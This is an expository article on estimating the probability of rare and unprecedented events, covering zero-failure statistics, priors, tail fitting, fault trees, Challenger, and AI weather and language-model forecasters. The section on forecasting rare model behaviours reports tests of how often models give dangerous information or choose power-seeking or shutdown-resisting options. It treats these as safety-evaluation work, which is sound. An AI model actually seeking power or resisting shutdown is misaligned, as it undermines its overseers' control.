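# AI estimates of rare and unprecedented events, and what human review adds to them

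## Rare and unprecedented events, and the AI systems that estimate them

Rare-event estimation means assigning a probability to something that has rarely or never happened, such as a heatwave more severe than any on record or the first serious failure of a new machine. Engineers, insurers and weather services have long made these estimates from counts of past events, physical models and expert judgement. AI systems now produce many of them too, and a person usually has to decide whether to act on an estimate as given or adjust it first.

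Suppose an organisation has run a new system 200 times without a serious failure, and someone must estimate the probability that run 201 ends in one. The observed frequency is zero, but an estimate of zero would imply that no precaution is worth any money. A probability of 1 in 300 would fit the record, since about half of all systems with that failure rate would get through 200 runs without a serious failure. A probability of 1 in 100,000 would also fit. Statisticians have rules for turning zero failures into an upper limit, but the probabilities below that limit span several orders of magnitude.

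People's estimates of the same risk can differ by a factor of 1,000. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the presidential commission's report on the Challenger accident, Feynman found that estimates of the probability of losing the vehicle and crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures, and management gave the very low ones. Feynman pointed out that the lowest figure implied NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

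### Events with precedents and events without

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use "rare" for any occurrence that is both important and atypical. That covers two situations worth distinguishing. A rare event, in the narrower sense, has a low probability but has occurred at least a few times in the record, as airliner accidents have. An unprecedented event has no instance in the record used to make the estimate. A serious failure on run 201 would be unprecedented if the record consists of the 200 runs.

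A reference class is the set of past cases that someone treats as similar enough to the present one to supply a frequency, and the base rate is the event's frequency within that class. Suppose a new system has completed 200 runs without a serious failure, and the older version it replaced failed seriously 12 times in 30,000 runs. If the reference class is "runs of either version", the base rate is 12 in 30,200, or about 1 in 2,500. If 8 of those 12 failures came in the older version's first 1,000 runs, the class "early runs of either version" gives 8 in 1,200, or 1 in 150. The class "runs of the new version" gives zero. The estimate for run 201 therefore depends on which class is chosen, even though the run itself is the same.

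Philosophers call this the reference class problem. An event can be classified in various ways, and its probability can change with the classification. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek argues that the classical, logical, propensity and subjectivist interpretations of probability each have a version of the problem, which is usually thought to trouble only frequentists, who define probability as a frequency. If he is right, calling the estimate a personal degree of belief does not avoid the problem. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that purely statistical tools can reduce the problem efficiently across a batch of predictions, but grants that they cannot solve it for an individual case such as run 201.

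Four failures in 2,000 runs give an unreliable estimate of 1 in 500 for a rare event, and another 2,000 runs would make it more reliable. An unprecedented event has a count of zero however carefully we count, so its estimate has to come from a wider reference class, a physical law, or an assumption about how things continue past the worst case so far. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) met this difficulty in *Beyond the record*, when they tested weather models on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. They rejected the distribution of past weather, a natural baseline for such a test, because by construction it gives zero probability to anything beyond the historical record. Instead, they compared the AI models with a physics-based forecast.

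Many harms are extreme values of something measurable, such as temperature, rainfall or weekly cases. The tail of a probability distribution is the part that holds these extreme outcomes, and a rare event often means crossing a threshold far out in the tail. In the running example, if the organisation logged how close each of the 200 runs came to a safety limit, it has 200 measurements that can help estimate the chance of failure, even though none of the runs failed.

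All of this assumes that the future resembles the record. A regime change is a change in the process that generates the data, after which earlier regularities no longer hold. If the organisation swapped a component after run 150, only the last 50 runs come from the system it is about to start, and the other 150 are relevant only to the extent that the swap made no difference. Regime changes are hard to spot because the old data look as reliable afterwards as they did before.

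### What the AI systems learn from and what they put out

AI estimators differ a good deal in their raw material, and this affects where they go wrong.

Some AI systems train on past measurements. An AI weather model learns from a few decades of past states of the atmosphere, whereas a physics-based model solves equations of motion. Small errors in the starting state grow quickly, so forecasters run an ensemble forecast, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states or models, whose spread expresses uncertainty. The estimated probability of an event is the share of ensemble members that predict it. If 4 of 64 members put Thursday's temperature above the record, the estimate is 4/64, or about 6%. Epidemic models of this type use surveillance counts to forecast a range of case numbers for the coming weeks, from which a user can estimate the chance of passing some threshold. Asch,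 Rossellini and colleagues (2026) found in *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* that the raw ensembles of several AI weather models were generally too narrow and misstated the likelihood of extremes.

A language-model forecaster is a large language model, usually with search and several passes of reasoning, that uses text to estimate the probabilities of future events. It receives a question with a deadline and a rule for what counts as "yes", and it returns a single probability. In *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey of the field, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) see the strongest case for such systems when the relevant information has not yet appeared in any numerical series, as with a policy announcement or an early outbreak report. They found no language-model system that beats the specialist models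 on the main weather and epidemic targets they reviewed, although such systems have approached human accuracy on some sets of event questions. They also warn that the confidence a model states in words is only weakly related to its accuracy. For run 201, a language-model forecaster could read the maintenance log and the incident reports of similar systems, which a count of failures leaves out, but it would produce a probability even if those documents didn't support one.

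The third approach is sampling. Researchers can run a simulator, or an AI system whose own behaviour is in question, thousands or millions of times. The estimate is the share of runs in which the event occurs. Dorman and colleagues treat a language model as a random process of this kind. The model draws each token (a word or piece of a word) from a probability distribution, so one prompt can lead to many different answers, a few of them very strange. The estimate comes from how often the behaviour occurs, not from asking the model how probable it is.

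Unlike weather forecasters studying record heatwaves, people testing a language model can collect more data just by using more computing time, but the event may still not appear in their samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports queries for which harmful outputs appeared only after 10,000 or more samples. Dorman and colleagues note that for a sufficiently improbable event, direct sampling will almost certainly return zero. The 200 clean runs had the same problem on a smaller scale. A model can also receive far more queries in public use than in testing. Suppose a harmful answer has a 1 in 100,000 chance per query. A test of 1,000 queries has about a 1% chance of producing even one, while a million queries from the public will produce about ten. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for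 this gap and reports that it can predict the emergence of undesirable behaviours across up to three orders of magnitude of query volume.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration and the Brier score are two standard ways to check a long run of probability estimates against what happened, whatever produced the estimates. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, about 2% of the events that a forecaster gives a 2% probability should happen. The Brier score is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Evaluators average this score over many forecasts, and lower is better.

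Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 systems a 2% chance of failing this year, and two of them fail. Her forecasts are perfectly calibrated. Her squared error is (0.02 − 0)² = 0.0004 for each of the 98 survivors and (0.02 − 1)² = 0.9604 for each failure, which averages to 0.0196. A colleague who called failure impossible in all 100 cases has a squared error of 0 for each survivor and 1 for each failure, which averages to 0.0200. Their scores differ by 0.0004, although only the forecaster warned of a real danger.

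A perfectly calibrated forecast can also be uninformative. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* with a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish between them. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and about 0.5% to each of the rest. The second forecast is more useful but less well calibrated, because one of the five cardinals given 10% won, a rate of 20%. The Brier score, where lower is better, favors the second forecast, at about 0.0085 compared with 0.0099 for the first.

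A Brier score also needs a baseline, since a low score may only mean that the questions were easy. The usual baseline is a constant forecast that gives every question the overall base rate. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) used this baseline for prediction-market questions put to language models without search. On questions that resolved from the end of June 2025 onwards, four Claude models from the second half of 2025 scored between 0.183 and 0.192, and the constant forecast scored about 0.216. Reading the questions therefore gave the models a modest gain over the base rate, though the gain may be slightly overstated because three of the four had listed training cutoffs later than the start of that period.

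### Good overall, wrong below 1%

A forecaster can be well calibrated overall and still be wrong by a factor of ten on the smallest probabilities, partly because such errors barely affect an overall check. Suppose a forecaster makes 1,000 forecasts. In 900 of them, the stated probability is between 5% and 95% and is correct. In the other 100, the forecaster says 0.1% when the true probability is 1%. On average, one of those 100 events will happen, rather than the 0.1 that the forecasts imply. One surprise in 1,000 forecasts would not show up in any overall check. But someone who relied on these forecasts and paid for precautions only when the risk exceeded 0.5% would have wrongly gone without them all 100 times.

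Ordinary cases determine the middle of a distribution, but the shape of the tail may come from little more than the modeller's choice of formula. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, show this with more than 81,000 pairs of one-day-ahead rainfall forecasts and observations from 112 stations in central Europe. They corrected a raw 51-member ensemble in two ways that differed only in the assumed family of curve. One used the logistic distribution, a common choice for rainfall, and the other used the generalised extreme value distribution, which statisticians have proposed as a better fit for extremes.

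Both corrections gave reliable forecasts by the usual checks. Allen and colleagues measured average accuracy with a relative of the Brier score for numerical outcomes, and the logistic version was about 1% better. But at 10 and 15 mm of rain, roughly the 99th and 99.5th percentiles of past measurements, its tail was much too light, so it gave too little probability to very wet days. The extreme-value version did far better in heavy rain, though it also failed some of the formal tests. Choosing between the two on average accuracy would therefore have selected the one that was less reliable in heavy rain. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) cautions that even training a model on a score that gives extra weight to extremes does not guarantee a calibrated tail.

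Raw ensembles are also limited by their size. With 50 members, the smallest probability above zero is 1 in 50, so the ensemble gives any event rarer than 2% a probability of either 2% or zero.

### What a person can do with the number

Human review of an estimate takes several forms. Checking the inputs means examining the data behind the estimate, for instance whether 150 of the 200 runs came from before the component swap. An adjustment moves the model's estimate up or down, say from 1 in 2,500 to 1 in 500 because run 201 will take place in unusual heat. An override replaces the model's estimate with the person's own. Averaging combines the model's estimate with one that a person made independently, in the hope that the two errors partly cancel.

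Each of these can also make a good estimate worse, and errors in either direction do harm. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that, in language model testing, an underestimate can miss a real failure mode, while an overestimate can raise false alarms or misdirect auditing effort. The person waiting to start run 201 therefore has to decide when to trust the number and when a person should change it.

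## Getting a probability from few cases or none

To estimate the probability of failure on run 201, an estimator has to define the event, choose a reference class, count the cases, choose a prior (a view, held before counting, of which failure rates are plausible) and state a range. Keeping to that order helps because someone who already has a number in mind can usually reach it by going back and changing the definition or the class. The prompt in *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of environments for training and testing language-model forecasters, includes a similar instruction to settle the base rate before weighing the details of the case.

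### Defining the event and counting it

A definition is good enough when two people reading the same log would agree on whether the event happened. "A shutdown of more than an hour, or any injury" probably meets that standard, but "serious failure" is too vague.

Changing the definition of failure can also remove failures from a record without making anything safer. Feynman found that this had happened with the Space Shuttle's main engines. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, treated a cracked turbine blade as a failure. NASA had found cracks in many blades, but it came to count only a complete fracture, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. In tests of AI models, too, the scoring rule defines the event, so a stricter judge that flags borderline answers will find a higher rate of harm in the same model (*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, 2026).

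A count of zero also depends on how hard anyone looked. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends that anyone reading a claim that a treatment had no serious side effects ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they followed, and for how long. If the log for the 200 runs records only failures that stopped a run, some of the runs counted as clean may have had other failures.

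### Three answers from 200 clean runs

In *Estimating Event Probabilities using Zero Failure Data*, Breitung and Maes (2015) recall a Canadian broadcast in which someone called the safety of a series of gas pipeline joints "absolute" because nobody had ever reported a failure at the site. The simplest way to correct that claim is to put an upper limit on the probability of failure.

If every run has the same unknown probability of failure, p, and no run affects another, the chance of 200 runs without a failure is (1 − p)^200. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, and at any higher p the chance is smaller still. Solving (1 − p)^200 = 0.05 gives a limit of 1.49%. The limit can also be approximated by hand. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p when p is small, so 200p is about 3 and p is about 3/200, or 1.5%. In general,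 the limit after n trials without the event is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

A limit of this kind still allows a wide range of true rates. In *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a robot skill could pass its exam only if it completed 100 episodes without a safety abort. A skill that aborts 1% of the time would meet that requirement 37% of the time. When the researchers ran four borderline skills on 300 new layouts, all four succeeded 96–97% of the time, but their abort rates were roughly zero, about 1%, and 3–4%, differences that the original 100 episodes couldn't reliably reveal.

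The rule of three gives a ceiling, and many decisions need a single probability. Laplace's rule of succession supplies one by starting from a uniform prior, on which every failure rate from 0 to 100% is equally plausible. Each rate then gets a new weight in proportion to how well it fits the record, which is (1 − p)^200. The probability that run 201 fails is the weighted average of all the rates:

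∫ p(1 − p)^200 dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)^200 dp = 1/(201 × 202) ÷ 1/201 = 1/202

Both integrals run from 0 to 1, and the answer is about 0.5%. Adding one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to the record gives the same answer, (0 + 1)/(200 + 2), without calculus.

The Jeffreys prior puts more weight on rates near 0% and 100%, in proportion to 1/√(p(1 − p)). Statisticians like it because the rule that produces it gives an equivalent prior whether they work in probabilities or odds. With this prior, the same averaging amounts to adding half a failure and half a success to the data, so the estimate is 0.5/201, about 0.25%, or 1 in 402.

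Both formulas need a clear unit of trial. Runs are easy to count, but many records cover a stretch of time instead. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, give the example of a region with no earthquake for ten years. Laplace's rule gives a 67% chance of another quiet decade if the decade is one trial, and 52% if each year is a trial. Sevilla and Erdil propose a formula that gives the same answer in any unit of time. After a time T without the event, the chance of going a further time t without it is 1/(1 + t/T). The chance of a second quiet decade is then 50%. After 200 runs without a failure, the formula gives a 1 in 201 chance of failure in the next run of equal length, almost the same as Laplace's rule.

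### Why the record cannot choose between them

Razzaghi describes another formula, which Bailey proposed in 1997 and risk analysts use in explosives testing. It sets the estimated rate at the value that would have given a 50% chance of observing no events.

J. B. S. Haldane's method gives a much lower probability. As Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023) explain in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, Laplace's uniform prior gives zero probability to the event never happening, however long the clean record. In 1932 Haldane gave that possibility half the prior weight. After 200 clean runs, its probability rises to 201/202. That leaves a 1/202 probability that failures do happen, in which case Laplace's rule gives run 201 a 1/202 chance of failing. The overall chance that run 201 fails is therefore 1/202 × 1/202.

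| Method | Figure for run 201 | Chance of 200 clean runs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of three (upper limit) | 1.5% | 5% |
| Laplace | 1 in 202 | 37% |
| Bailey | 1 in 289 | 50% |
| Jeffreys | 1 in 402 | 61% |
| Haldane | 1 in 40,804 | 99.5% |

The lower the rate, the better it fits a record of 200 runs with no failures, and a rate of zero fits best. The runs are therefore evidence against high rates, but they contain almost no information about how far above zero the true rate is, so that part of the estimate comes from the prior. The choice of prior matters much less once there are failures to count. With 20 failures in 200 runs, Laplace's rule would give 10.4% and the Jeffreys prior 10.2%.

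Statisticians often call the uniform and Jeffreys priors "noninformative" because they are supposed to have little influence on the result. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, reject the label for cases with a count of zero, since equally respectable noninformative priors give very different answers. They also point out that both priors put half their weight on rates above 50%. That is too pessimistic for a machine that anyone would be willing to start. Haldane's prior is too optimistic here, because it gives an even chance that exceptions are impossible. That is reasonable for a mathematical conjecture but hard to defend for a machine whose predecessor failed 12 times.

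### Bringing in a second reference class

A better prior uses what people knew before the first trial. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* argues that Laplace's rule usually overstates the chance of an unprecedented event because it starts from 50%. In 1950, the first year after two countries had nuclear weapons, the rule would have given a 50% chance of nuclear war within the year. The paper proposes replacing 1/(N + 2), where N is the number of trials without the event, with 1/(N + M + 2), and choosing M so that the formula gives a sensible answer before any trials.

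For run 201, a sensible starting point is the failure rate of the older version of the system, which failed 12 times in 30,000 runs, or 1 in 2,500. Setting M + 2 to 2,500 makes the estimate 1 in 2,700. But 8 of those 12 failures came in the older version's first 1,000 runs, and the new version is also at an early stage. If the reference class is early runs, the starting point is 1 in 125 and the estimate becomes 1 in 325. Both reference classes are defensible, but the estimates they produce differ by a factor of about eight. The choice between Laplace and Jeffreys changes the estimate only by a factor of two.

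*Zero failure data* (Atwood and Vaurio, 2014) reports that borrowing data from similar equipment often gives more accurate results than a noninformative prior. How much weight to give the borrowed data is a separate decision that can matter just as much. Winkler and colleagues consider a new dye for medical imaging. The old dye caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and the new one caused none in its first 167. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the new dye's rate. Winkler and colleagues instead used a prior that averaged the old dye's rate and gave a 95% chance that the new rate was less than five times as high. They estimated a 0.022% chance that the next patient would have a serious reaction.

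That is about a seventh of the old dye's rate, which seems a large drop to base on 167 patients. With the old dye, a group of that size would have had no cases 78% of the time. The estimate fell so far because their prior carried the weight of only 28 patients. If they had given the old dye's record the weight of 5,000 patients, the estimate would have been 0.145%, barely below the old dye's rate. An estimate that relies on a borrowed record should therefore come with both the borrowed rate and the weight given to it.

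### Stating a range

Someone who thinks early runs are the right comparison could report a best estimate of 1 in 325 for run 201, a range from 1 in 2,700 to 1 in 200 under other defensible choices, and an upper limit of 1.5% from the record alone. The range shows how much the answer depends on judgement and isn't a confidence interval.

Reporting only the upper limit can mislead, even when it is meant to be cautious. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme that had produced about 13,000 correct negatives. By the rule of three, the test's false-positive rate was at most 3 in 13,000. Using that limit made a false alarm look likely and put the probability that she had the disease below 2%. With a best estimate of 1 in 14,000 instead, the probability was 5.3%. Drug regulators face a milder version of this problem. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings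 of investigating safety signals* notes that assigning a frequency of 3/n to a side effect that never appeared in trials can make it look more common than it is.

### Breaking the event into steps

Even when there are no failures to count, the events that lead to failure may be common. A fault tree starts with the failure and works backwards through its causes, joining them with AND gates, where every cause must occur, and OR gates, where any one is enough. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes using the finished tree to find the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of faults that would cause the failure, and to calculate the failure's probability. An event tree starts with an initial fault and works forward through each safeguard that might stop it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) includes both kinds of tree among its tools for estimating the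 probability of harms from AI.

Suppose the new system fails seriously only if it overheats, the alarm misses the overheating, and the automatic shutdown doesn't work. The system overheated in 10 of its 200 runs, or 1 in 20. In bench tests, the alarm missed 1 case in 50 and the shutdown failed 1 time in 50. Multiplying the three rates gives an estimate of 1 in 50,000, which is far lower than the 200 whole runs could support on their own.

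That multiplication is valid only if the steps are independent. The third factor should be the probability that the shutdown fails *given* that the system has overheated and the alarm has missed it, which the bench tests didn't measure. If the alarm and the shutdown share a power supply, whatever disabled one may well have disabled the other. If the shutdown fails in half the cases where the alarm does, the probability is 1/20 × 1/50 × 1/2, or 1 in 2,000, which is 25 times the naive product. Adding a third safeguard on the same power supply would lower the naive product further but do little to reduce the real risk.

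The Shuttle's designers used four identical computers that ran the same algorithm on the same inputs and compared results, which protects against a broken computer but not against a mistake in the algorithm. A fifth, independent computer could handle the descent if more than two of the four failed. The temperature sensors were less well protected. NASA kept using a type that sometimes failed, and eventually had to call off a launch when two failed at the same time.

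Leaving out a branch also makes the total too small. The 1 in 50,000 figure covers only overheating, so if a software fault could cause the same failure, its probability has to be added.

Even so, the tree takes account of overheating, which the failure count ignores. Overheating is a precursor, an event that tends to come before the failure, and ten cases of it are a much firmer basis for an estimate than zero failures. If the log also records how hot each run got, extreme value theory can use those temperatures to estimate the chance of a run hotter than any so far.

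### The Challenger estimates

Before the Shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, NASA had recorded a precursor of the accident. Hot gas had eroded the O-rings, the rubber seals in the joints of the solid-fuel boosters, on several earlier flights. On one flight the erosion had reached a third of the depth at which a ring failed in an experiment, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the design didn't allow for any erosion at all. Nobody understood why the erosion was worse on some flights than on others, so nobody could rule out erosion three times as deep on the next one. NASA's mathematical model of the erosion was only a curve fitted to scattered data, with some points at twice the predicted value.

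Managers put the Shuttle's chance of failure at 1 in 100,000 per flight, and engineers put it at 1 in 100. The record before Challenger's last flight, the programme's twenty-fifth, couldn't settle the dispute, because a vehicle with a 1% failure rate would complete 24 flights safely 79% of the time.

The range safety officer, Louis Ullian, had used a wider reference class of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, of which 121 had failed, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable if the first few flights of each design were left out, since engineers are still finding mistakes then. Special care over parts and inspection might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but he thought 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach. Each Shuttle had two boosters, so the risk from the boosters was double these single-rocket rates. NASA officials answered that the earlier rockets had carried no crew,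 and that for a crewed vehicle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

Estimates for the main engines varied even more. NASA's managers put the chance of engine failure at 1 in 100,000, engineers at the manufacturer at 1 in 10,000, NASA's own engineers at the Marshall centre at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100. Feynman based his estimate on the test record, which showed about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running, only three of them in the second half. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one surprise. Each engine runs for 500 seconds per mission, so that meant a chance of 1 in 500 per engine per mission, before counting known but unsolved problems. This estimate is rough, but unlike with the managers' figure,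 anyone can see what went into it and dispute each part.

### When the model itself may be wrong

A detailed model can produce a probability far smaller than any record could confirm. According to Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, such a figure is really the probability of the event on the condition that the argument behind it is sound. The probability someone should act on has two parts:

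P(event) = P(event if sound) × P(sound) + P(event if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a model's estimate of an event's probability is 1 in a million, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model is seriously flawed, in which case the event's probability is 1 in 100. The total probability is then 0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001, or about 11 in a million, of which 10 in a million comes from the possibility that the model is flawed. For an ordinary risk, a correction of that size is trivial, since adding 10 in a million to an estimate of 10% gives 10.001%.

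A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is, if anything, too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, though most were rounding or copying mistakes. A serious flaw can also come from an incomplete model. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

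The main examples come from particle physics. An analysis for a collider at Brookhaven, New York, used an argument of about 30 steps to put the risk of creating a dangerous form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would add up to a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere in the argument. After the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom found a gap. The argument relied partly on the Earth's survival, but observers could only ever find themselves on a planet that had survived. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Mangano spoke of a probability below 10^−40 for a black-hole disaster at the later and larger collider at CERN, near Geneva. When the figure is that small, almost all the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the reasoning is wrong.

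### Is the correction just another guess?

Nobody knows the probability of the event if the model is flawed, and Ord and colleagues agree that it is the hardest part to estimate. If the chance of a flaw in the example above ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, and the chance of the event given a flaw ranges from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, the correction ranges from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000. That is a factor of 10,000, so the figure of 11 in a million doesn't deserve much trust.

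But leaving the correction out is also a guess that its value is zero, the one value we can be confident is wrong. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that the Challenger engineers had no large trials to draw on either, and that rough expert probabilities are unavoidable when someone has to choose. If the chance of a flaw is 1 in 1,000, the formula also implies that the correction adds less than 1 in a million only if the event's probability is below 1 in 1,000 given that the model is wrong. A reviewer can ask whoever presents the model's figure to argue for that limit.

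The Brookhaven case shows that a risk can be low even when the argument for its being low is flawed. After correcting for the gap in the original argument, Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk below 1 in a trillion per year, lower than the original limit. Ord and colleagues accept that an error could lie in either direction, but reply that when the stated probability is already close to zero, nearly any alternative is higher.

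For run 201, the reference classes can make the guess less arbitrary. If the fault tree is wrong, it is natural to fall back on the estimate we would have made without it. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that the tree has missed a cause or wrongly assumed independence. With the early-runs estimate of 1 in 325 as the fallback, the total is 0.9 × 1/50,000 + 0.1 × 1/325, or about 1 in 3,100. With 1 in 2,700 as the fallback, it is about 1 in 18,000. In both cases, most of the estimated risk comes from the fallback, so a reviewer's time is better spent on the reference class and the shared power supply than on refining the bench tests.

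A second, independent argument can reduce the correction for the chance that the first is wrong, because both would have to fail. The safety case for the CERN collider used three arguments about black holes it might create. They should evaporate. If they didn't, they should keep their electric charge. If they lost their charge, the survival of dense stars shows that they would grow too slowly to matter. Two AI models trained on the same records aren't independent in this way, since a gap in the records would mislead them both.

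## Extrapolation and simulation beyond the data

Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, can extrapolate from the hottest of the 200 runs to temperatures that none of them reached. The other way to go beyond the recorded data is to build a simulator and produce the event in it.

### Fitting only the tail

If we fitted one curve to all 200 temperatures, its far end would depend on the choice of formula, as it did with the rainfall forecasts of Allen and colleagues. In extreme value theory, the analyst instead picks a high threshold and fits a generalised Pareto distribution only to the amounts by which values exceed it. The theorem behind this choice is roughly the equivalent, for extremes, of the central limit theorem for averages. For most distributions common in practice, these amounts get closer to the generalised Pareto form as the threshold rises, whatever the rest of the distribution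 looks like.

The chance that a value X lands more than y above the threshold u is then

P(X > u + y) = P(X > u) × (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

P(X > u) is the share of values above the threshold, which the analyst can count. The scale, σ, reflects the typical size of an exceedance, and the shape, ξ, controls how quickly the tail thins out. When ξ is 0, the bracketed term becomes e^(−y/σ), so each further unit cuts the chance by the same proportion. When ξ is positive, the chance eventually falls more slowly, and when ξ is negative, the tail ends at a maximum value, σ/|ξ| above the threshold.

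Suppose 1% of values exceed the threshold, the scale is 1, and the system fails at 10 units above the threshold.

| Shape | Exceedances that pass 1 unit | Pass 3 units | Pass 5 units | Chance that any one value passes 10 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 35% | 2.8% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 0 | 37% | 5.0% | 0.7% | 4.5 in 10 million |
| 0.2 | 40% | 9.5% | 3.1% | 4 in 100,000 |

A shape of 0.2 makes failure about ninety times as likely as a shape of 0, and a shape of −0.1 makes it impossible. Yet the three shapes are hard to tell apart close to the threshold, where nearly all the data are. With a 1% threshold, a record of 2,000 values has 20 exceedances. On average, one of them would pass 3 units if the shape were 0, and two would if it were 0.2. The standard error of a fitted shape near zero is roughly 1/√k, where k is the number of exceedances, so 20 of them determine the shape only to within about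 ±0.22. Narrowing that to ±0.05 would take 400 exceedances, or 40,000 values. The 200 runs would leave only two temperatures to fit. A lower threshold yields more exceedances from the same record, but the extra ones come from the ordinary part of the distribution, where the theorem does not apply.

Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, used a simplified climate model that needs little enough computing to run for 50,000 summers, so they could check fits of this kind against a known answer. They fitted the generalised Pareto distribution to 100 different sets of 400 simulated summers. The correct frequencies of extreme heat waves fell within the spread of the fits, even for the rarest events. But the result depended so strongly on which summers were in the set that they judged the method unreliable, and someone working from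 real weather records has only one set.

A longer record doesn't help if the extremes have a different cause from the milder values. The formula extends the pattern of the milder exceedances, so it applies only if the same process generates ordinary and extreme values. Suppose the temperatures in the 200 runs vary with the weather and the workload. The fitted tail then describes a very hot day with a very heavy load. A stuck coolant valve would raise the temperature for another reason, and the 200 temperatures can't be used to estimate how often valves stick. So a reviewer should ask what physical event would push the value that high, and whether the record includes any cases of it.

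### From a small test to a large deployment

Jones and colleagues measure each query's elicitation probability, the probability that the query makes a language model produce an unwanted behaviour on any one attempt. This gives a tester data to fit even when 1,000 queries have produced 1,000 harmless answers, because one of those queries may have a 1 in 100 chance of producing the behaviour and another a 1 in 100 million chance. If the behaviour is one fixed string of text, the tester can calculate a query's elicitation probability from the model's token probabilities, without sampling the same query repeatedly.

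Jones and colleagues extrapolate from only the ten riskiest queries. They convert each query's elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. They then fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extending the line to a share of 1 in 100,000 gives a forecast for the riskiest query among 100,000. Using a straight line means assuming that the tail's shape parameter is 0 instead of estimating it, which is difficult.

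Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10^−8, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of 10^−6. When the number of queries grew tenfold, the size of the exponent fell by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If it keeps falling by a quarter with each tenfold increase, the riskiest of 10,000 queries will have a probability of 10^−4.5, or about 1 in 32,000, and the riskiest of 100,000 will have a probability of about 1 in 2,400.

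Jones and colleagues tested the method on two Claude models from 2024 and the corresponding base models. They used 100 to 1,000 queries seeking dangerous information to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 new queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they went from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about a factor of 50. If the 72% and the 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by an average factor of at least 3,000.

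They compared this with a log-normal curve fitted to all the queries, not just the top ten. The log-normal curve's average error was 2.4 orders of magnitude, and it underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method. The gap was wider when they forecast how common high-risk queries would be from tests that had contained none. The tail method was then off by about 0.8 orders of magnitude and the log-normal curve by 3 to 4.

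A separate experiment used multiple-choice questions about whether a model would do things such as seek power or resist shutdown. The tail method's average error in forecasting the highest probability of a bad choice was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. But its error was 0.14 when no probability in the test had passed 0.5, which is when someone needs a forecast. The log-normal curve's error in those cases was 0.18, so the tail method was only modestly better.

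A forecast based on ten queries depends on which ten happened to be in the test. Its accuracy also depends on later queries coming from the same source as the test queries. That was true in the experiments, but real users find new uses for a model, and attackers change their approach when one fails. Jones and colleagues did not study such shifts. They also could not check forecasts more than three orders of magnitude ahead, because that would have required generating millions or billions of queries. They expect the line to continue, which is reasonable, but a company that tests 1,000 queries and then serves a billion would be extrapolating over six orders of magnitude.

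### Importance sampling

Simulation replaces an assumption about the shape of the tail with a model of how the event comes about. Plain sampling runs that model many times and counts how often the event occurs. If it occurs h times, the relative error of the estimated probability is about 1/√h, so an estimate to within 10% takes about 100 occurrences. For a one-in-a-million event, that means 100 million runs, which would take more than three years at one second per run.

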